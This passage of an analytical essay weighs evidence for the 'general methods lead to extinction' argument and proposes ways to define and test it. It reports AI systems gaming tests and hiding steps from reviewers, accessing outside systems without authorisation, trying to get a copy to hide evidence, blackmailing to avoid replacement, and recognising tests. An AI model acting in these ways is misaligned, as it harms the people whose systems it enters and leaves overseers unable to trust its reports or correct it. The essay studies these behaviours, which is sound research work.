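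Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the achievable improvement grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no real benefit and risks doing harm. Doubling the best achievable improvement requires quadrupling log M, so a developer with a thousand comparisons would need about a trillion. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons (R² of 97 to 99 per cent). If the comparisons have to come from people, this is another case where human input limits what compute can achieve.

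### Reward hacking in recent language models

Recent language models provide a test in a very different kind of system. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in small grid-based worlds that researchers had designed to expose safety problems in older reinforcement learning agents. Without any training on the task, the models collected a high visible reward while doing worse on a hidden safety objective. Training them on the visible reward increased that reward further but did not improve safety, and sometimes made safety worse.

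Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave coding agents problems that the agents could appear to solve by hard-coding the expected answers or editing the test files. They observed explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and misaligned behaviour by both of these and Google's Gemini CLI. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine learning tasks and judged that seven leading agents hacked their reward in 57.1 per cent of runs. Prompts that stressed valid results reduced this by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted solutions they had recognised as invalid. The paper calls its rate a lower bound, but planted shortcuts may be easier to spot than those in real research, so the rate in ordinary work could be lower.

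Cheating can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. On its standard setup, METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested, and the estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

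| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It also notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

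METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggests that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. It adds that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. This concern has some basis, because OpenAI had reported attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. But, like S.K.'s suggestion that models recognise tests, it needs independent evidence before anyone uses it to dismiss a low rate of misbehaviour.

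In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic later assessed four incidents in which its own Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during evaluations. It described some of the behaviour as reckless but found no goals beyond the assigned task. Anthropic was judging its own products, and METR has begun an independent investigation. If Anthropic is right, the incidents show that a system can cause harm by pursuing a narrow task too far, but they are not evidence of a lasting wish to harm people or gain power.

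### Do more capable models cheat more?

*SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on tests they could see with their scores on hidden tests of the same specification. Nearly all did well on the visible tests. The gap between the two scores was smaller for stronger models, but none eliminated it. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise found less reward hacking in larger models, but even with 32 billion parameters, clean data and an improved reward, the rate was still 11.9 per cent.

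In contrast, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that in one environment, visible hacking appeared only above a certain model size. *HARVE* (2026) tested whether eight reward models preferred good answers to ones designed to exploit them, and a model with 20 billion parameters did worse than several smaller ones.

One possible explanation is that a more capable model can solve more tasks honestly, so it has less use for shortcuts, but it can also find more of them. Suppose models cheat only when they cannot solve a task honestly, and take some invented numbers. A weak model that solves 20 per cent of tasks and exploits a shortcut in 10 per cent of the rest cheats 8 per cent of the time. A middling model that solves 40 per cent and exploits a shortcut in 70 per cent of the rest cheats 42 per cent of the time. A strong model that solves 90 per cent and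 exploits a shortcut in 90 per cent of the rest cheats only 9 per cent of the time. If the strong model then gets harder tasks, solves only 30 per cent of them and still exploits a shortcut in 90 per cent of the rest, its rate rises to 63 per cent.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) fits this picture, since most of the five models it tested cheated more as tasks became harder. Models that kept a memory of earlier games also tended to keep cheating once they started. If difficulty matters this much, falling cheating rates on a fixed set of tasks may not predict much about how models will behave on the more ambitious work people give them next. The picture is incomplete, however, because agents in *BAITBENCH* sometimes submitted an exploit they knew was invalid, which suggests that their willingness to cheat matters as well as their need to.

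### Evidence that developers can reduce these failures

Language models have become far better at following instructions since GPT-1, as Barnett and colleagues emphasise. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), an Anthropic-led study, tested whether AI systems could now do some of the work of correcting alignment failures themselves. It covered ten failures, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying them on a small language model and building on one another's results.

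The agents' score was the geometric mean of the improvement on three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if it brought no improvement on one of them. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities. For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements mostly persisted in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

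The agents' best methods also beat the best proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers on the seven failures for which humans had submitted ideas. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score and the humans closed 20 per cent. The conditions favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

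This is good evidence that developers can train away failures they know how to measure, and that doing so is getting cheaper. It counts against any version of the extinction argument that relies on training being unable to reliably influence behaviour outside the training examples. It is much weaker evidence about failures that nobody has thought to measure, or about a system that behaves well because it recognises a test. The agents themselves provided a small example of the problem, as Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs for cheating, such as resubmitting an unchanged method to get a luckier score or hiding a forbidden step from the reviewer.

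Anthropic's assessment of its security incidents is similarly mixed. In a simulated version of one incident, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. That is a large improvement, but the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real one. Anthropic also admits that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

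OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats GPT-5.6 Sol as having High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement. METR agrees that the model could not fully automate AI research, though it relied partly on test results from OpenAI. OpenAI's ratings concern what the model could help someone do, not what it tends to do on its own. On the model's own behavior, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's documentation also acknowledges cases of cheating.

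Anthropic concluded in 2025 that the worrying behaviour of Claude Opus 4 did not amount to a major new risk. Belshaw, in *The phrase 'opportunistic blackmail' is not one you want to read*, quotes its reasons, which were that the model lacked "coherent misaligned tendencies", generally preferred to behave safely, and was poor at pursuing misaligned drives independently. The first two are directly relevant to the divergence premise. The third is a limit on ability, so it will offer less reassurance as models improve. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in favourable ratings, which is a reason to want outside confirmation. Both have also published findings that reflect badly on their models.

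### The dispute over "alien drives"

In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares look for signs of strange drives in unusual cases, since they consider ordinary helpfulness weak evidence. As Barnett and colleagues summarise them, the supplement offers six:

- Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, schemed, wrote self-spreading programs and left messages for itself.
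- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in an invented scenario.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this is recognisably human behaviour, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and even Hitler was human. They also say that such behaviour is rare, which is probably true in ordinary conversation, but how often it occurs depends on the situation. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in invented scenarios where harmful acts would help a model achieve its goals or avoid replacement. Models from every developer sometimes misbehaved, and in one scenario Claude Opus 4 chose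 blackmail 96 per cent of the time. Agents also often cheated in *BAITBENCH*, which gave them an easy opportunity to do so.

Anthropic has since attributed the blackmail mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). This explanation supports Barnett and colleagues in one respect, because the behaviour would come from human writing. But imitating fictional machines is not the same as having human motives. The explanation would also make the blackmail weak evidence about general methods as a class, since an agent trained without such text would lack this source of the behaviour.

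Yudkowsky and Soares reply that human-like behaviour may only be a mask, and they think what matters is which drives select it. They point out in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, another page of the supplement, that ChatGPT will say people should not encourage someone in a psychotic state, and then encourage such a person itself. They add in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time need not be 95 per cent nice. This is a fair warning against inferring motives from behaviour, but it also applies to bad behaviour, since a model that occasionally blackmails someone in a test need not have a settled drive to do so.

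Joe Carlsmith questions the word "alien" for a different reason. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he argues that pretraining on so much human writing plausibly gives models human-like representations of concepts such as honesty and helpfulness. A model that understands honesty isn't necessarily honest, but it may be easier to train to be honest. Carlsmith is also alarmed by the prospect of having to rely on AIs with such poorly understood motives. He disclosed that he was about to take a job at Anthropic.

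We may not need human or alien drives to explain the cheating and flattery on the list. A coding model earns rewards by passing tests, and a chatbot can earn them by pleasing its users, so Gao and colleagues' results would lead us to expect both behaviours from optimising too hard against an imperfect measure. GenProg's empty list was the same kind of cheating, and GenProg had no human motives to imitate. We can therefore learn more about the wider class of general methods from these cases than from the others on the list. They suggest that any powerful optimiser may exploit a flawed objective, but not that it will then develop hostile goals.

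## How could the definition be made precise enough to test?

Cases where evolved programs and language models exploit their rewards are evidence about general methods only if people agree on which systems count as general methods. A good definition covers the systems the argument is about and lets people decide whether a system belongs before they know how it behaves.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which regulates developers of very large models, lists criteria for state officials to use when recommending changes to its definitions. If possible, developers should be able to tell before training whether a definition applies to them. The decision should also be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify it. These are reasonable criteria for a scientific definition too.

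### Alternatives to the compute definition

A definition by recipe matches the narrow reading of "current techniques". Anyone with access to a project's plans can check whether the project follows the recipe, but a laboratory can fall outside the definition by changing one step.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested a broader version in 2016. He used "prosaic AGI" to mean a system that could reproduce human behaviour without any fundamentally new discovery about how intelligence works. Developers could already write code that might become superhuman with enough compute and adjustment. He left the architecture and the optimisation method open because the safety proposals of the time hardly depended on them.

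Christiano wanted to choose a research problem that people could start on immediately. He put the chance of building prosaic AGI at over 10 per cent, partly because learning algorithms with plenty of compute and data had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that required an understanding of thought. Sutton drew a similar lesson three years later, but he accepts any new idea that scales, while Christiano's category excludes systems that depend on a fundamentally new idea. People will disagree about which ideas are fundamentally new. For example, long chains of reasoning could count as a new idea about intelligence or as another use of reinforcement learning.

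A definition by descent starts from a past discovery and includes every system whose methods developed from it, as in the family tree in Astral Codex Ten. The class is small if the chosen ancestor is the transformer and very large if it is the neural networks of the 1950s. Membership is easy to establish when developers reuse published methods, but harder when they reach similar ideas separately. If a neuroscientist worked out the cortex's learning rule from brain tissue, and it happened to resemble one used in deep learning, the rule would not be a descendant of deep learning.

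The last alternative defines the class by how its systems are made, as systems that are grown by optimisation and that their makers do not understand. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explain the danger of deep learning this way in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and add that nobody can adjust a system's weights by hand to give it a particular goal. This definition combines the book's conditions about techniques and understanding. Its drawback is that nobody can know how well the makers will understand a system until they have built it.

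### Applying the definitions to two systems

The first system is a larger language model, trained in the usual way with 10^27 FLOP. The second is the brain-like learner that Steven Byrnes expects, which he guesses would need about 2 × 10^22 FLOP or less. In *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Shapira describes it as based on actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one component chooses actions, another predicts how much reward will follow, and the system uses errors in the predictions to improve the choices. Shapira reports that Byrnes puts the probability of doom at 90 per cent.

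| Definition | Larger language model | Brain-like learner | Coverage | Ease of deciding in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Yes | No | Narrow | Easy, until someone modifies the recipe |
| Prosaic AI | Yes | No, if it needs the undiscovered algorithm Byrnes expects | Medium | Difficult, because people disagree about what is fundamentally new |
| Descent | Yes | No from the transformer; unclear from deep learning; probably yes from neural networks | Depends on the ancestor | Fairly easy for published methods |
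| Production process | Yes, at present | Probably, since it would learn its contents | Wide, but only while understanding is poor | Difficult before training |
| Compute | Yes, on the loose reading | Yes, if it improves as Byrnes expects | Very wide | Possible only after scaling experiments |

Every definition includes the language model, but for different reasons. If researchers learned to read its weights and predict its choices, it would no longer fit the definition based on production process, but it would still fit the others. The definitions already disagree about whether to include the brain-like learner. Evidence from language models applies fairly directly under the recipe definition, but that definition leaves out Byrnes's main worry. The compute definition covers that worry, but anyone who uses it needs a reason to think that the two kinds of system would behave alike.

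Defining the paradigm as AI descended from neural networks would cover almost as much as the compute definition and would be easier to check. But it would exclude artificial evolution of ordinary computer code, even if the method improved with compute and produced programs nobody understood. So the compute definition is still worth fixing for an argument about general methods.

### Repairing the compute definition

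The definition first needs a minimum rate of improvement. A simple rule would be that each tenfold increase in compute must remove at least 10 per cent of a method's remaining errors. Testers should use tasks where a perfect score is possible, so they don't have to estimate an irreducible loss as they would for text prediction.

The definition also needs a range of compute over which the rule must hold. In the invented example, the hand-built system's first three tenfold increases in compute remove about 34, 16 and 6 per cent of its errors, so it passes twice and then fails. The general method with a floor of 0.12 passes four times and narrowly fails on the fifth, when its errors fall by 9.96 per cent. Requiring the rule to hold for four tenfold increases would therefore include this general method and exclude the hand-built system.

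The range of compute used to test a method should start at the smallest amount with which the method does clearly better than guessing. A fixed starting point, such as 10^23 FLOP, could miss a brain-like learner that had already reached human level with less. A method that has not yet been tested across the whole range should remain unclassified.

Toby Ord's figures for OpenAI's reasoning models give a rough check on the 10 per cent rule. They imply that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute removed about 29 per cent of o1's errors on a mathematics competition, and about 37 per cent of o3's over the full range of four tenfold increases. Both figures are well above the 10 per cent minimum, but they cover only one kind of task. To count as general, a method should pass in several unrelated fields, such as mathematics, programming, navigation and game playing, with the same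 training procedure in each.

The second repair is to write the loose reading of human data into the definition. People may supply more examples, tasks and judgments as compute increases, but the hand-written rules for getting from a question to an answer must stay the same. Testers should also publish a second curve with the human data held fixed, so that anyone who prefers Sutton's stricter reading can use the same experiment.

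Third, whoever proposes the definition should list excluded systems beforehand. The list should include expert systems, whole brain emulations, search programs whose objective and model of the world people wrote by hand, and programs written line by line by AI systems acting as researchers. The last exclusion is somewhat arbitrary, but it settles in advance whether the compute used by those AI systems counts. To respect the book's condition about understanding, the list should also include any system whose makers can predict, say, 95 per cent of its choices in new situations from its internal workings.

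### Adding the premises

Even the repaired definition identifies only a class of methods. The extinction argument also needs its premises about capability, opacity, goals, divergence and defeat, and each should come with an observation that would count against it. The capability premise would be in doubt if performance stopped improving at about human level in every field despite a hundredfold increase in compute. An ability to reliably read a system's aims from its weights would cast doubt on the premise about opacity. If agents trained on long tasks never pursued an outcome outside those tasks, the premise about goals would look weaker. If people and weaker AI systems repeatedly contained a stronger one in exercises, that would be some evidence against the premise about defeat, though only for systems that people can safely test.

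Divergence is the most disputed premise, and it matters for extinction only if developers fail to correct the unintended goals. Barnett and colleagues expect repeated correction to work. A useful test should therefore be one on which they and the pessimists would bet differently. The following claim is an example, and Yudkowsky and Soares have not endorsed it:

> Suppose developers use any method that meets the repaired definition to train an agent for tasks of at least 50 steps. They correct the agent until it breaks their written rules to gain reward in no more than 3 of 300 new situations designed by outsiders. They then train a successor by the same method with 100 times as much compute, and apply the same kind of correction. The successor will break the rules to gain reward in at least 15 of 300 further situations, which are made hard enough that it can solve about the same share within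 the rules as the first agent could.

The claim would be false if a successor broke the rules in 3 situations or fewer. If it actually broke them 5 per cent of the time and the situations were independent, the chance of so few violations would be about 1 in 6,000. A count from 4 to 14 would fall short of the prediction, but it would be sensible to treat it as inconclusive and repeat the test. Matching the difficulty prevents the successor from passing only because it has less need to cheat.

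The testers should also agree beforehand how to deal with an agent that recognises tests. They could mix the test situations with ordinary work and measure how well the agent distinguishes the two. If it is right more than 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, the trial should count for neither side. Nobody could then dismiss a good result by saying that the agent must have known it was being tested.

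The claim covers every qualifying method, so a single good result would refute it. Christiano made a related point in reply to researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. He said it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, since this is a claim about every approach anyone might try. The pessimists could instead claim that corrections fail for most methods, but they would have to test this weaker claim separately.

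A refutation would lower confidence in the extinction argument without settling it. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.5 to the claim that corrections stop working as systems become more capable. They think violations have a 0.8 probability of returning if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. If the violations don't return, their probability for the claim should fall to 0.22. If the violations do return, it should rise to 0.73. These numbers are invented, but anyone proposing the test should publish their own before running it.

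Some evidence already bears on the claim. In the Anthropic-led study by Chen and colleagues, most of the improvements persisted in models up to 4.7 times larger, which is mildly encouraging for the optimists. But the study did not test a corrected system's successor trained with a hundred times the compute. A proper trial would be expensive, and it could not yet include the brain-like learner, which no one has invented.

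### What a compute threshold can do

Existing laws show what a compute-based definition can achieve with a single number. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. That figure remains in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which follows the text consolidated on 27 July 2026.

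California's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The model must also be a foundation model, meaning one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the law took effect on 1 January 2026. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* also gives the 10^26 threshold in its account of the law.

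Neither threshold depends on whether a method scales. A foundation model that gained nothing from its last tenfold increase in compute could still exceed both. A brain-like learner trained with 2 × 10^22 FLOP would fall below the European threshold by a factor of 500 and the Californian one by a factor of 5,000, however steeply it improved with more compute. The thresholds therefore classify these two systems the same way as a definition by recipe.

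Lawmakers chose compute as a sign of what a model can do. A recital of the EU Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for thresholds that strongly predict a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Because the prediction can be wrong, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold, and must amend the figure when better algorithms or hardware require it. The California Legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that it may need further laws to address them.

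Scher and colleagues propose a much stricter agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would have to approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and smaller runs would need no permission. They compare these limits with the 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, since a number leaves less room for dispute than a verbal description. They use compute as a proxy for capabilities, which they would rather limit directly, because nobody can confidently predict capabilities before training.

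They do not think a limit on compute would be enough. They cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^22 FLOP could match what takes 10^24 today in a little over four years. Gundlach and colleagues found that many past gains depended on scale, so small runs might catch up more slowly, but a new method could also bring a sudden jump. The agreement would therefore ban or monitor research into making general-purpose systems more capable or much cheaper to train, but leave most work on specific applications alone.

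The restrictions could extend to other paradigms that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Examples include brain-inspired AI, fast genetic algorithms and old-fashioned symbolic AI, so the restrictions could cover even more than the compute definition does. Scher and colleagues say that other paradigms would probably need far less compute than deep learning, and that the agreement would not be robust if one of them succeeded.

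Their most useful tool for handling unknown techniques is a whitelist, which would limit any run above 10^22 FLOP to approved methods. Nobody would have to describe a dangerous technique to prohibit it. Byrnes estimates that a brain-like learner would need 2 × 10^22 FLOP, so it would be prohibited unless its method was on the list.

Detecting such a run would be harder. By the proposal's figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week, and a cluster that size is just small enough to stay outside declared facilities. Training the learner on one would take about two weeks. If training needed less than half the computation Byrnes estimates, it would not require approval, and only the restrictions on research would apply.

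### The case for leaving the definition loose

Someone issuing a warning may have good reasons not to be this precise. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is meant to warn people about superintelligence by whatever route it arrives, and a list of dangerous methods drawn up today might omit the one that matters because nobody has described it yet. Even simple ideas can go unnoticed for a long time. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes mentions wheeled suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, both of which people could have made many years earlier.

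Precise boundaries also give people a reason to work around them. A company facing a limit of 10^24 FLOP could train at 9 × 10^23, or move some of the computation to a stage the rule doesn't count. This would exploit a flaw in a written objective, much as GenProg did with its empty list. That is one reason for regulators to keep some discretion, and Scher and colleagues would let officials revise the categories of restricted research as conditions change.

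A warning also requires less certainty than the book's thesis. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify halting the development of superintelligence. *Summary* (2026), a short account of the same proposal from their institute, MIRI, says that building superhuman AI with "present methods" would most likely end in catastrophe. This claim is weaker than the book's, and one harmless superintelligence would not refute it.

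These are good reasons for a loose warning, but they aren't evidence that the probability is 10 per cent rather than 1 or 90. For that, people need narrower claims they can test on weaker systems. Supporters of the warning can keep it broad while publishing and dating such claims, and replace them as methods change. When a new method appears, they should say whether the warning applies to it before anyone knows how the resulting systems behave. They could do this now for Sutton's continually learning agents and LeCun's world models.
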